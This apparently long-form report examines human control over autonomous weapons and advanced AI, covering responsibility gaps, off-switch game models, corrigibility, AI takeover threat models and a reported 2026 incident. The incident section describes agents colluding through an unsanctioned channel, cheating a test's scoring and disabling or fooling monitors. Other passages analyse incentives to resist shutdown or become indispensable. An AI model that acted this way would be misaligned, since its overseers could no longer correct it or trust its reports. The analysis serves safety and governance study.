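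In the drunk driver's case, one person makes both the earlier choice and the later mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases with several people and a machine, starting with an airline pilot. Modern airliners have a collision-avoidance system that can swerve away from another aircraft and coordinate with its system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to the system. But she can override it, and sometimes should, such as when the other pilot is obviously overriding his.

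If the cockpit makes it impossible for her to do the right thing in an emergency, she can't fix that once the emergency has begun. She therefore has a duty to check beforehand, or have someone check for her, that the system will let her act as she should. If she could have checked and didn't, her responsibility for a collision traces back to that failure.

The pilot can't check everything herself, however. She has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed to do their part, that person may be responsible. Designers also have a duty to make the pilot's check possible. It would be unfair to blame her for missing a fault that nobody could find from the cockpit.

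Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the condition is meant to do more than supply someone to blame, because a person who meets it can act to prevent the harm.

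### When knowledge and authority are in different hands

Suppose a company builds a patrol drone that looks for rocket launchers. In daylight, it mistakes a loaded farm trailer for a launcher 1 time in 1,000. At dusk, it does so 1 time in 50. The designer reports both figures in a technical annex. Because 90 percent of the tests took place in daylight and the rest at dusk, the overall error rate is about 0.3 percent (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%), and the company truthfully advertises 99.7 percent accuracy in its brochure.

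A buyer at the defence ministry reads the brochure and signs the contract. A commander, who has seen only the ministry's summary, orders a patrol at dusk. An operator launches the drone and watches a map that shows its position but not what it sees. The drone destroys a trailer and kills the farmer.

| Person | Knew about the problem at dusk? | Could have prevented the attack? | Expected to answer for it? |
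|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Yes | Not after the sale | No, she thought the army would |
| Buyer | No | Yes, by restricting the drone's use | Only for cost and delivery |
| Commander | No | Yes, by waiting for daylight | Yes |
| Operator | No | He had a stop button, but couldn't see the trailer | No, he was following orders |

Nobody in the table has a yes in every column. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar failure, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience.

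Whether there is a gap here depends on what the commander was "in a position to understand". If the annex was on her desk and she didn't open it, she is like the pilot who skipped her check. If the company kept it confidential, or the figures were on page 600 of a document that arrived the same afternoon, she was not in a position to know, and an assessor should look more closely at the buyer and the designer. So an assessor needs to find out what the person in each post could realistically have learned, not only what documents existed.

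Even a commander who reads everything may not be able to judge it all. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, lists what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the laws of war in the place where it would be used, whether the enemy could take it over, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite this list and conclude that official procedures, such as the NATO targeting steps on which Roorda relies, don't ensure that commanders can judge these things in practice.

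In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests doing this work before the operation, when there is time to think. Her model is the document in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would study a system in simulations, slowed down for very fast systems and sped up for very slow ones, and then sign a directive authorising its future actions. The same person would then both understand the system and have authority over it. But unlike a patient's decision about her own treatment, the commander's directive also affects strangers who have not agreed to it. It also would not have saved the farmer unless the simulations had included farm trailers at dusk.

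### What carries over from command responsibility

International criminal law already holds military superiors responsible for acts they did not commit. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a commander is guilty if she had effective control over subordinates who committed a crime, knew or had reason to know about it, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or punish them. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined *effective control* as the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. Formal rank alone doesn't establish this control, and someone without formal rank may have it.

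Command responsibility doesn't apply directly to a machine, because it presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which normally requires a guilty state of mind. A commander who knowingly sends a drone to attack civilians commits the crime herself, so prosecutors can charge her without the doctrine. The farmer's case is harder because the commander intended nothing unlawful.

The part about prevention applies well to drones. A commander who can ground the drones or recall one in flight has the material ability to prevent an attack. An assessor can test for this ability much as a court would, by ignoring job titles and finding out whose order stops the drone. If the commander will lose contact with a drone once it launches, she can prevent an attack only by not launching it.

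The knowledge requirement also carries over, and it becomes more demanding over time. The commander may have had no reason to suspect a problem before the farmer's death, but once she has read the report, she can't treat a second death at dusk as a surprise. This depends on reports reaching her. If ten units use the same drone and none of them shares its incident reports, each of the ten commanders could have a first accident that they had no reason to expect.

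A commander who learns only afterwards that her soldiers committed a massacre can still do her duty by having them prosecuted. If an autonomous drone did the killing, she can't punish it, but she can ground it, report the fault and insist on a repair. These measures may prevent further deaths better than a prison sentence would, but they don't condemn anyone for the killings.

A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, and he is guilty if he obeys it. Command responsibility normally makes his commander guilty too. If a machine replaces the soldier, only the commander can be guilty, so she would have to bear responsibility that the law usually divides between two people. Courts might reasonably want stronger proof of her control before they hold her solely responsible.

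States can also answer for harm without anyone going to prison. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* describes how a claims commission awarded Ethiopia US$1.5 million for deaths and injuries from landmines after its war with Eritrea. The mines had kept working without human oversight, but the commission still held Eritrea responsible because it had laid them. Compensation of this kind doesn't require anyone to have foreseen a particular explosion. It gives victims some redress, but it doesn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to accept responsibility for each death.

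### A gap in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps don't exist. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that the supposed gaps are either accidents, for which nobody is to blame, or cases in which someone is indirectly to blame because they could have prevented the harm earlier, as a drunk driver could have.

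So if the commander should have read the annex, or the buyer should have asked for it, they are indirectly to blame for the farmer's death. If everyone did all that we could reasonably expect of them, it was a terrible accident.

The second option is hard to accept in Sparrow's example, where the aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers on purpose. This looks like a crime without a criminal, but perhaps only because we imagine a human doing it. Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap partly by the condition that a human who did the same thing would be responsible, and he notes that the definition then covers animals too. If a bear kills a hiker, we don't usually think a culprit is missing, even though a human who did the same would be a murderer. Instead, we ask whether the park should have closed the trail.

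Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think we should ask a similar question about machines. In their view, the real danger is a *control gap*, which exists when an agent has causal control over what happens but lacks the moral control it ought to have or imitate. By moral control they mean responsiveness to moral reasons, as in guidance control. The drone can destroy a trailer but can't take into account that a farmer is driving it. Such a gap exposes people to unacceptable risks even if nobody has been hurt, so they propose a duty to close it, or at least to reduce the risk to a morally acceptable level.

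They suggest four ways to do this: making artificial agents into moral agents, providing meaningful human control, safety engineering, and social control. The first is far off for a drone, if it is possible at all. The others could mean that a person who can see the trailer has to approve the attack, that the drone can't fire at dusk, or that a regulator refuses to license it until the company fixes the fault.

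This approach is more useful before an accident, because testing the drone can reveal a control gap, whereas a responsibility gap appears only after someone has died and those involved have given their excuses. But someone must be responsible for closing the gap. If the designer and the ministry each think it is the other's job, the farmer is no safer. The tracing condition is therefore still necessary to decide in advance whose job it is.

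*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) recommends splitting the old concept of a responsibility gap into *epistemic responsibility gaps*, which concern knowledge, and *control misalignments*. The distinction matters to designers because the remedies differ. Better records will help if investigators can't tell who approved the dusk patrol or what the drone's sensors showed when it fired, but not if it is clear from them that nobody was in a position to stop the drone.

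For the patrol drone, the easiest improvement would be to show the commander what the designer knows when she needs it. The launch screen could show the error rate for the current light instead of the average, and require her to accept it by name. She would then have the knowledge, the authority and the expectation of answering for the result, which would meet the tracing condition. But suppose the army sends out 300 patrols a year at dusk and each one meets one loaded trailer. With an error rate of 1 in 50, it can expect six wrongful attacks a year. If commanders read the warning and launch anyway, it can still expect six, though we will know whom to hold responsible. The designer could prevent all of these attacks by stopping the drone from firing at dusk.

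## Judge control over systems more capable than their supervisors

The drone's designer could prevent the attacks at dusk because she knew how the drone went wrong. People who supervise a system that does the task better than they do may not have this knowledge. When the system does something unexpected, they may not be able to tell a mistake from a good decision that they don't understand.

The extreme case is a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. *Control Inversion* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people could not control one. Aguirre thinks AI gives people power only while it remains a tool. As it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, he expects it to absorb their power instead, so the first company or country to build a superintelligence would not possess it for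 long.

### Aguirre's five requirements

Aguirre defines meaningful human control as people's ability to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

The engineer can give her billing agent new instructions, confine it to a copy of the database, reject an edit and stop the program. But she lacks a fifth kind of control, which is understanding what the agent is doing, and this weakens the other four.

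An emergency stop can also come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work for AI agents, and that some of their actions may be impossible to undo. If an agent has already emailed wrong bills to 10,000 customers, stopping it won't unsend the emails.

Many ordinary things fail Aguirre's test. A bomb fails because nobody can overrule it after release. Wood's unsupervised weapons would also fail, though Wood thinks people control them. The stricter standard makes sense for a superintelligence, which could run for years and affect everyone. People's aims would change in that time, and they would need a way to change the system's behaviour to match.

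Aguirre gives three arguments that people can't have this much control over a superintelligence. Controlling it would be a contest with a faster, more strategic opponent. Even if it shared our aims perfectly, the gap in speed and complexity would make control impossible or meaningless. And competition and commercial pressure would keep developers from building strong controls. Only the first argument depends on the system's aims conflicting with ours.

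### A contest with a stronger opponent

A system can have a reason to resist human control without being hostile to people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a capable system with a settled goal and people who can stop it or change that goal. If they intervene, the system achieves less of its original goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to make intervention less likely. This argument develops earlier ideas from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom about why a machine might protect itself and its goals.

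The argument applies to a system whose goal is for people to flourish. Such a system would have no reason to get rid of people, but it might still achieve more, by its own standards, if they never overruled it. In the extreme case, people would formally keep a veto but never be able to use it. However, the system has much less reason to avoid a veto if it treats one as a correction that could reveal something about its goal or its own mistakes.

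A system with a reason to resist human control won't necessarily succeed, but *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) supports a similar claim with computability theory, the study of what computers can and can't calculate. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. The paper argues that predicting whether a superintelligence will do harm is subject to the same limit.

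But this limit applies only to a test that has to work for every program. People could run only programs they can check, much as the Rust compiler rejects code it can't confirm is safe, including some that would have worked. Aguirre thinks controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers used formally verified systems, whose properties they can prove mathematically, and expanded their abilities gradually. He believes this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities. So his conclusion applies only to the path developers are on now.

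It is also unclear what people would lose if AI systems became powerful. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes the power *to* do things from power *over* others. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and her patients can do more too. AI systems could likewise gain a great deal of power to do things without taking any from people.

Bales describes three ways people could still be disempowered. AI systems could hold illegitimate power over them (*domination*). People could also lose the ability to build good lives for themselves (*incapacitation*) or lose their influence over how civilisation develops (*disenfranchisement*).

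How much harm the systems do depends largely on their goals. A program that has to advise on one stock trade in the next minute has little use for a country's resources, while one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more resources. Even then, an AI system might do better to trade with people than to use force, because people could retaliate, use the AI systems they still controlled, or ally with its rivals. Bales also points out that a system has a reason to dominate people only if it is strong enough to do so but still needs their labour or they still pose a threat to it. A much stronger system might instead take the resources people depend on.

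He concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly plausible if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and pursue goals without limit, but that the arguments for expecting such systems are speculative. The same is true of Aguirre's contest, which is a good reason not to build a superintelligence with a fixed goal and hope to outwit it later, but leaves open whether developers could build one that accepts correction.

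### When a machine has a reason to accept a veto

Most models of a rational agent give it an incentive to stay switched on, since it can't achieve anything while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a machine can instead have an incentive to let a person switch it off, if its goal is to do what that person wants and it isn't sure what that is.

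In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot considers an act that may or may not be good for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a good act is worth +10, a bad one is worth −8, and switching off is worth 0. The robot thinks the act is good with probability *p*, and the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring to her has a cost, because with probability *pe* she stops a good act and loses 10. It also has a benefit, because with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) she stops a bad act and saves 8. So deferring beats acting when

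8(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) > 10*pe*, or *e* < 8(1 − *p*) / (10*p* + 8(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that the act is good | Average result of acting at once | Average result of deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time | Deferring beats acting if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0.8% |

If the robot's act is equally likely to be right or wrong, the robot does better to defer even to a fairly poor judge. Once it is 90 percent sure the act is right, a person who errs 10 percent of the time is no longer good enough to defer to, for the same reason that the caseworker's corrections made accurate software worse. If the acts also become harder to judge, the person's error rate will rise while the highest error rate that justifies deferring falls.

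*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows that she is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the robot first learns about the person's preferences from what she communicates. The robot never disables its off switch if she is perfectly rational. If her reasoning is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain of what she wants, and even then it may disable it.

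People's ability to correct a machine becomes a weaker reason for it to defer to them as the machine gets better. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that capable machines will defer for that reason.

A machine can also be overconfident. For example, a robot might be 90 percent sure that each of its actions is good when only 60 percent are. It would not defer to a person who errs 20 percent of the time, because it would estimate that deferring is worthwhile only if the person errs less than 8 percent of the time. Its average payoff would be 2.8 from acting, compared with about 4.2 from deferring. An assessor should therefore check whether the actions that a system rates as 90 percent likely to be good turn out well about 90 percent of the time.

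A machine also has more reason to defer when a bad act would do more harm. If it is 99.9 percent sure that an act is good, and a bad act would do 8 units of harm, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 0.08 percent of the time. If a bad act would do 1,000 units of harm, the limit rises to about 9 percent. A very capable machine could therefore have good reason to ask before doing anything that might be disastrous, even if it rarely needs to ask otherwise.

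All of this assumes that the machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, which Aguirre denies in his first argument. A machine with some other fixed goal would gain nothing from her opinion. The example also assumes that the machine knows how often she errs and that switching off is harmless, but switching off a missile-defence gun during an attack is not harmless.

### The slow chief executive

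Aguirre's second argument applies even to a machine that shares our aims. He imagines a human chief executive whose fast-growing company runs at fifty times her speed. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff live through 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

Suppose a company's staff work 50 times faster than the woman who runs it. If they need a decision from her only 20 times in a 40-hour week of their own, she gets 25 requests for every hour she works and has less than two and a half minutes for each. When she takes an hour to read a report, they wait 50 of theirs. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes how the staff, who mean well but can't run a company this way, develop procedures that need her less and less. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which builds AI systems, and he finds this analogy for human supervision of AI quite persuasive.

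Speed alone would not necessarily make her lose control. She could set budgets and forbid certain actions in advance, the kind of control Wood defends for weapons nobody watches. She could also reserve for herself the decisions that can wait. If a merger can wait a year in company time, she has about 40 working hours to consider it. Or she could slow the company down. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes legal and hardware limits on the computing power used to run AI, partly to stop it from operating too fast.

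The complexity of the company's work is a harder problem, because she has to rely on her staff's summaries. If they summarise fairly, she may still control the company's general direction. But if they pick the facts that will lead her to the decision they already prefer, they are the ones making the decision, even though she approves it sincerely and the company does exactly what she has approved.

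The person who began the online discussion *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* suspects that a superintelligence, even a friendly one, would predict and influence people so well that their choices would be an illusion. Another contributor replies that it could be able to manipulate people but built not to want to, and that it would listen to what they asked for and carry it out as they intended.

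The reply seems right but incomplete. Many people could manipulate their elderly parents and don't, and the parents still make their own decisions. But the tracking condition alone can't rule out manipulation, because a system that first shapes people's wishes and then follows them will meet it. An assessor would also need to ask how people came to have those wishes, and whether they would have them if they had got their information from someone else. Similarly, in Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a decision isn't a person's own if it comes from hidden manipulation.

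The reply also makes people's control depend on the machine's restraint. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) identifies this as a paradox of *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. A corrigible superintelligence would accept limits that it could overcome. It might do so because it values accepting them, but someone would have to give it that value, which is the alignment problem again. It might instead work out on its own that keeping people's trust helps it govern well, but that would be a good reason only while it needed their trust.

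Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment. The slow executive with loyal staff gets what she wants, but she can't make them obey if they stop being loyal. Whether she has any control depends partly on how control is defined. If people can direct a system only because it is aligned with them, a claim that they control it is a claim about its character, and evidence that the stop button works can't establish that.

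### Pressure to hand over more

The third argument is about the people who build and use AI. Aguirre thinks that competitive races, economic pressure to delegate and the possibility that AI systems will spread on their own all undermine strong controls. Only the last of these may involve a machine acting against people's wishes.

People can lose the use of a stop button without anyone tampering with it. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical study of shutdown, shows that an AI system can obey every shutdown request, and make sure that people ask whenever they need to, yet still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If stopping it would do great damage, a careful person may have no reason to ask. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem in organisations that keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services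 afterwards.

For example, suppose the engineer's company finds a fault in its billing agent that will cost $3 million if the agent keeps running. Repairing it would mean stopping the agent for ten days, which would cost $10 million because nobody else can send bills any more. The director reasonably leaves it running. If the company had kept a manual process that cut the cost of stopping to $1 million, she would have stopped the agent. An assessor who wants to know whether a company can shut down a system should ask the company to run without it for a day.

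*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* predicts that such dependence will spread, with people gradually leaving more of their government to a superintelligence as it performs better on more problems. The paper compares this with emergency powers. The Roman Republic, for example, sometimes appointed a dictator with sweeping authority for a limited time. Such arrangements worked for long periods, but they tended to expand and become normal when the conditions that kept them stable weakened.

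These pressures make strong control less likely but not impossible. Aguirre notes that governments have made enormous efforts to control their most powerful weapons. In *Keep the Future Human*, he recommends building *Tool AI*, which doesn't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any biologist but does nothing else would qualify. He thinks such tools can stay under meaningful human control, so he isn't pessimistic about every system that outperforms its supervisors at something.

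### How weaker parties direct abler ones

People often direct those who know much more than they do. A patient can't judge surgical technique, but her surgeon needs her consent to operate. Legislators know less about medicines than the drug approval agency does, yet they write its rules and set its budget. So a supervisor's lower ability doesn't always rule out control, which is probably the strongest reply to Aguirre.

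The patient mostly controls the aims. She decides whether to live with a painful knee or accept the risks of an operation, and a year later she can tell whether the knee still hurts. She is unconscious while the surgeon works, so she has no operational control when it matters most. Other people and institutions make up for what she doesn't know.

She can ask a second surgeon, for instance. But a second opinion adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes, as with the caseworker who had already seen the software's verdict. Two copies of one AI model are likely to share many mistakes, and even different AI reviewers of scientific papers raised the same points far more often than human reviewers did. A supervisor who wants rival experts may have to get them from different developers, and even those may have learned from much the same data.

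The patient can also think about a planned operation for weeks, and legislators can hold hearings before the next budget. A fast machine acts before its supervisors can deliberate unless someone makes it wait. Developers could require a delay before irreversible actions, but a delay costs money and a competitor may not impose one.

A careless surgeon can lose her licence, and an agency that ignores its instructions can lose its funding or its leaders. A sanction can deter without making anyone suffer, so it might work on a machine even if, as Sparrow suspected, machines can't be punished. A system that achieves less when it is switched off might behave well to avoid being switched off. But it would then also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, which is the problem that *The Veto Variable* identifies. Sanctions on the company that runs the system avoid this problem, provided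 the company can still control the system.

Surgeons and officials have a limited advantage over the people they serve, because they are experts in one field, need sleep, and are patients and citizens themselves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* similarly describes the advantage of human holders of power as "bounded and socially embedded", whereas social enforcement might not work on a superintelligence. The examples of patients and legislatures show that people can direct a system that is better than they are at one job, as long as rivals, time and sanctions are available. They offer much less support for control over a system that is better at everything, including the work of its rivals and inspectors.

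### What AI agents did in 2026

No superintelligence exists to test these arguments on, but AI agents already cause some of the same problems. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

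METR also found that the most advanced models reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks, so people could probably monitor them by reading that reasoning. Real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and agents could disable or fool them.

A month later, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found when they investigated. About 1,200 agents running in separate environments used an unsanctioned channel to work together. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat throughout the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the results.

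The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. At 20 seconds per message, one person would need about 389 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, to read them all. The records also weren't fully reliable, since 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake.

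The agents seem to have been trying to work out how the test was scored, and these accounts show no sign that they sought power for its own sake. This fits the more modest version of the first argument, in which ordinary goals are enough to bring a machine into conflict with its supervisors. It also fits the second argument, because nobody intervened for four hours and the agents, though far short of superintelligence, produced more than a person could read.

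It also casts doubt on the popular remedy of letting AI systems check each other. Agents that share a goal and can communicate don't provide independent checks, however many there are. In this case, hundreds of them cooperated on something that any one of them could have reported. Monitoring by a different model with a different task might work much better, but an assessor should ask for evidence that the monitor raises the alarm when the agents it watches would benefit if it stayed silent.

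### Whether a worse judge should keep the veto

If a machine judges better than the person supervising it, knows how reliable it is, and shares our aims, letting that person overrule it will make the results worse. With the values used above and a 90 percent chance that each act is good, a person who errs 30 percent of the time lowers the average result from 8.2 to about 6.1, a loss of about a quarter.

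Whether the veto is worth the loss of accuracy depends on its purpose. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, identifies five common purposes of human control and argues that people should state theirs before deciding how to organise it. Supporters hope control will protect safety, dignity and responsibility, among other things. If the welfare office wants only accurate decisions, a caseworker who makes them less accurate should stop overruling the software. But a claimant might reasonably want another person to hear her case even if the software is right slightly more often.

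One contributor to *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* asks why anyone would want to control a superintelligence that shares our values, when the alternative is a flawed group of officials. One answer is that people would first have to find out whether it shares their values, rather than assume it does. Keeping a veto gives them some protection in the meantime.

Another answer is that people may want to govern themselves even if AI systems would do it better. Bales describes a future in which people live happily on Earth while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the galaxy. Nobody would be poor or oppressed, but humanity would have no say in most of what civilisation did. He doesn't settle whether this would count as disempowerment, because that depends partly on whether it would be bad. Most of us wouldn't take the vote away from people who choose badly, which suggests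 that having a say matters apart from its results.

People could keep much of their say over decisions, with little loss in results, by reserving only the most important ones for themselves. If a person who errs 30 percent of the time can veto 10 of every 1,000 decisions, and the decisions are otherwise alike, the total result falls by about 0.3 percent. The difficulty is choosing those ten, since the machine may also be better at identifying which decisions matter most.

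### A machine's veto over people

The argument about better judges can also support letting machines restrain people. In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, Smith (2016) asks whether machines should sometimes be able to stop people from using force. For example, a weapon might block an attack on a hospital marked on its map. Smith thinks that demanding human control counters the myth that technology is infallible but entrenches "the myth of individual infallibility".

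He finds the same attitude on the road. In 2016, cars generally had no device to limit their speed or to stop a drunk person from starting the engine, although either could save many lives. An international treaty requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. When states amended it to allow for automation, they accepted that a driver is in control if she can override the system or switch it off, even if it is a safety system. But systems that meet international vehicle regulations don't need an override.

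Smith suggests that an attack could require both a person's informed decision to kill and the machine's agreement, so that either could veto it. This makes most sense when mistakes are very harmful. Suppose that 90 percent of proposed attacks are lawful and worth +10 each, while the rest are unlawful and worth −1,000 each. A person who errs 10 percent of the time averages −1.9 per proposed attack, which is worse than never attacking. If a machine that also errs 10 percent of the time, independently of her, has to agree as well, the average rises to about +6.3.

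But the two vetoes together block 19 percent of lawful attacks instead of 10 percent. Smith acknowledges that a machine that wrongly refuses to fire could leave soldiers unable to defend themselves. People may also attack more readily if they expect the machine to stop anything unlawful, which would raise the share of unlawful proposals.

The line between restraining an attack and starting one isn't always clear either. Israel's Harpy flies over a wide area and dives into enemy radars. One could say that it chooses its own targets, or that a person attacked the whole area and the weapon spared everything except the radars. Smith concludes that asking who controls whom may not reveal whether the whole system is under control. He would ask whether the system still works when one of its human or machine parts fails.

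*Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) also considers having AI control humans in war, policing and disaster relief, where people decide under stress and with limited information. A machine's veto doesn't have to weaken human control in the broad sense, because people can decide in advance to accept it. The people who wrote the hospital rule still control it, even when it stops a soldier who wants to break it, as long as they can repeal it.

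### Control over a being with moral standing

So far, the only objection to controlling a machine has been that it might make the results worse. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2023) asks when complete control over robots and AI is unambiguously good in itself. He thinks control could be a virtue if it is a form of self-control, as it might be when the system is an extension of its user. The thermostat that carries out its owner's decision could be an example.

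Complete control over a humanoid robot may represent something bad. Someone who orders around an obedient machine that looks and behaves like a person is acting out a relationship that would be wrong with a real person, even if the robot feels nothing. Designers who mean to keep a machine under complete control therefore have a reason not to make it look human. This concern doesn't apply to software without a human form, at least not in the same way.

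However, controlling another person isn't always wrong. Bales discusses a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays in which position. The coach has power over them, but they consent and the coach uses that power for their benefit. Parents also control young children, who haven't consented. Control seems wrong when it is complete, permanent, or exercised without regard for the interests of whoever is under it.

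If an AI system had interests that mattered morally, some of Aguirre's five requirements would be harder to justify than others. Behavioural boundaries seem acceptable, since we already limit what people may do and sometimes detain dangerous people. An emergency shutdown might also be acceptable if the system could resume afterwards, but deleting it might be more like killing. Changing its goals without its agreement is the hardest to defend, because we would call this brainwashing if someone did it to a person. But people may need this power most if they gave the system the wrong goals.

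Bales remarks that if AI systems had moral standing and outnumbered people, a society in which they had most of the influence might be just, once it existed. That doesn't mean we should want to create one. Until such a system is built, developers can decide not to make a being they would have to control against its interests.

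## Decide whether the control is real, a cover or a useful fiction

If an assessor has found that people have substantive control over a system, an accurate description of that control can stand. Many claims, however, overstate the control people have. Some are *covers*, which make nominal control look substantive and leave someone else to suffer the consequences. Others are *enabling fictions*, which don't mislead anyone who relies on them. It does good to withdraw a cover, but withdrawing an enabling fiction may remove the only reason anyone had to check the system.

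### Errors, lies, ideals and fictions

Suppose an army's officers approve strikes within seconds, on a computer's recommendation. Four people say that a human decides on every strike:

- A new member of parliament believes it, because nobody has told him how little time the officers have. He has made an error.
- An arms dealer knows how little time they have and says it to win a contract. She is lying.
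- A general means it as a goal and gives officers more time each year. He is stating an ideal, and we can judge him by how close the army gets.
- A judge rules that the law will treat the commander as having decided on every strike. Everyone in court knows that she didn't, but the ruling stops her from pleading ignorance. The judge is using a fiction.

A claim of human control is worded the same way in all three cases, so an assessor has to find out what the speaker believes and what the listeners will do because of the claim.

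In *The Philosophy of 'As If'* (1911), the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger argued that people often think best with ideas they know to be false. A mathematician can treat a curve as a series of tiny straight lines, and an economist can treat people as purely selfish. Unlike a hypothesis, which we test for truth, a fiction only has to be useful. Vaihinger thought criminal law worked this way too, because courts treat people as free whether or not they are. He also warned that people may begin to treat a fiction as a hypothesis and end up defending it as a dogma. Something like this may have happened to "meaningful human control", which one of its inventors reportedly called a political concept. Officials now often discuss it as a property that a weapon either has or lacks.

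Lawyers have used fictions deliberately for centuries. In the 1770s Anthony Fabrigas, who lived on Minorca, sued the island's British governor in London for imprisoning and banishing him. English procedure required him to name a place in England where this had happened, so his lawyers stated that Minorca was in the London parish of St Mary-le-Bow. The court did not let the governor dispute it. Lord Mansfield, the judge, explained that people may contradict a legal fiction for any purpose except to defeat the one it serves. The fiction allowed Fabrigas to hold the governor to account without deceiving anyone.

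The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who wrote a series of articles on legal fictions in 1930 and 1931, thought a fiction was wholly safe only if people used it fully aware that it was false, and that it became dangerous once they believed it. A fiction therefore differs from a lie in that the listener isn't supposed to believe it.

The term "enabling fictions" comes from *Human Rights, Inc.* (2007), in which the literary scholar Joseph Slaughter applied it to human rights law and to novels about growing up. Slaughter argues that human rights law presupposes the kind of person it is meant to create. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. This was false as a description of 1948, when much of the world lived under colonial rule or racial segregation. But people whose governments denied them these rights could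 quote the declaration, and courts and lawmakers could build on it.

Extending Slaughter's term "enabling fiction" to human control is this report's proposal; he was not writing about machines. Bareis and Bächle come close to it in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, though they do not call human control an enabling fiction. They write that the meanings of "meaningful human control" and "autonomous" are "constructed and constructive rather than descriptive", and that simulations of future wars create "as if" realities that influence real decisions.

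### The safety driver in Tempe

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems can end up protecting the system, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, they take the moral and legal blame even though they had limited control over what it did, and the technology keeps its reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it. In an abstract on the same subject, University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, she observes that keeping a "human in the loop" assures people that human judgement can always overrule the machine.

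One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission said that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. The operators did make the accident worse, but the control room gave them power over the pumps without the information they needed to use it well.

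Elish opens her article with a more recent case. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's official investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), establishes most of the sequence of events, and Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot* add details of what the software was doing.

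| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg, roughly 110 metres ahead |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its mind about what she was, and each time it started tracking her afresh |
| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her as if she were standing still |
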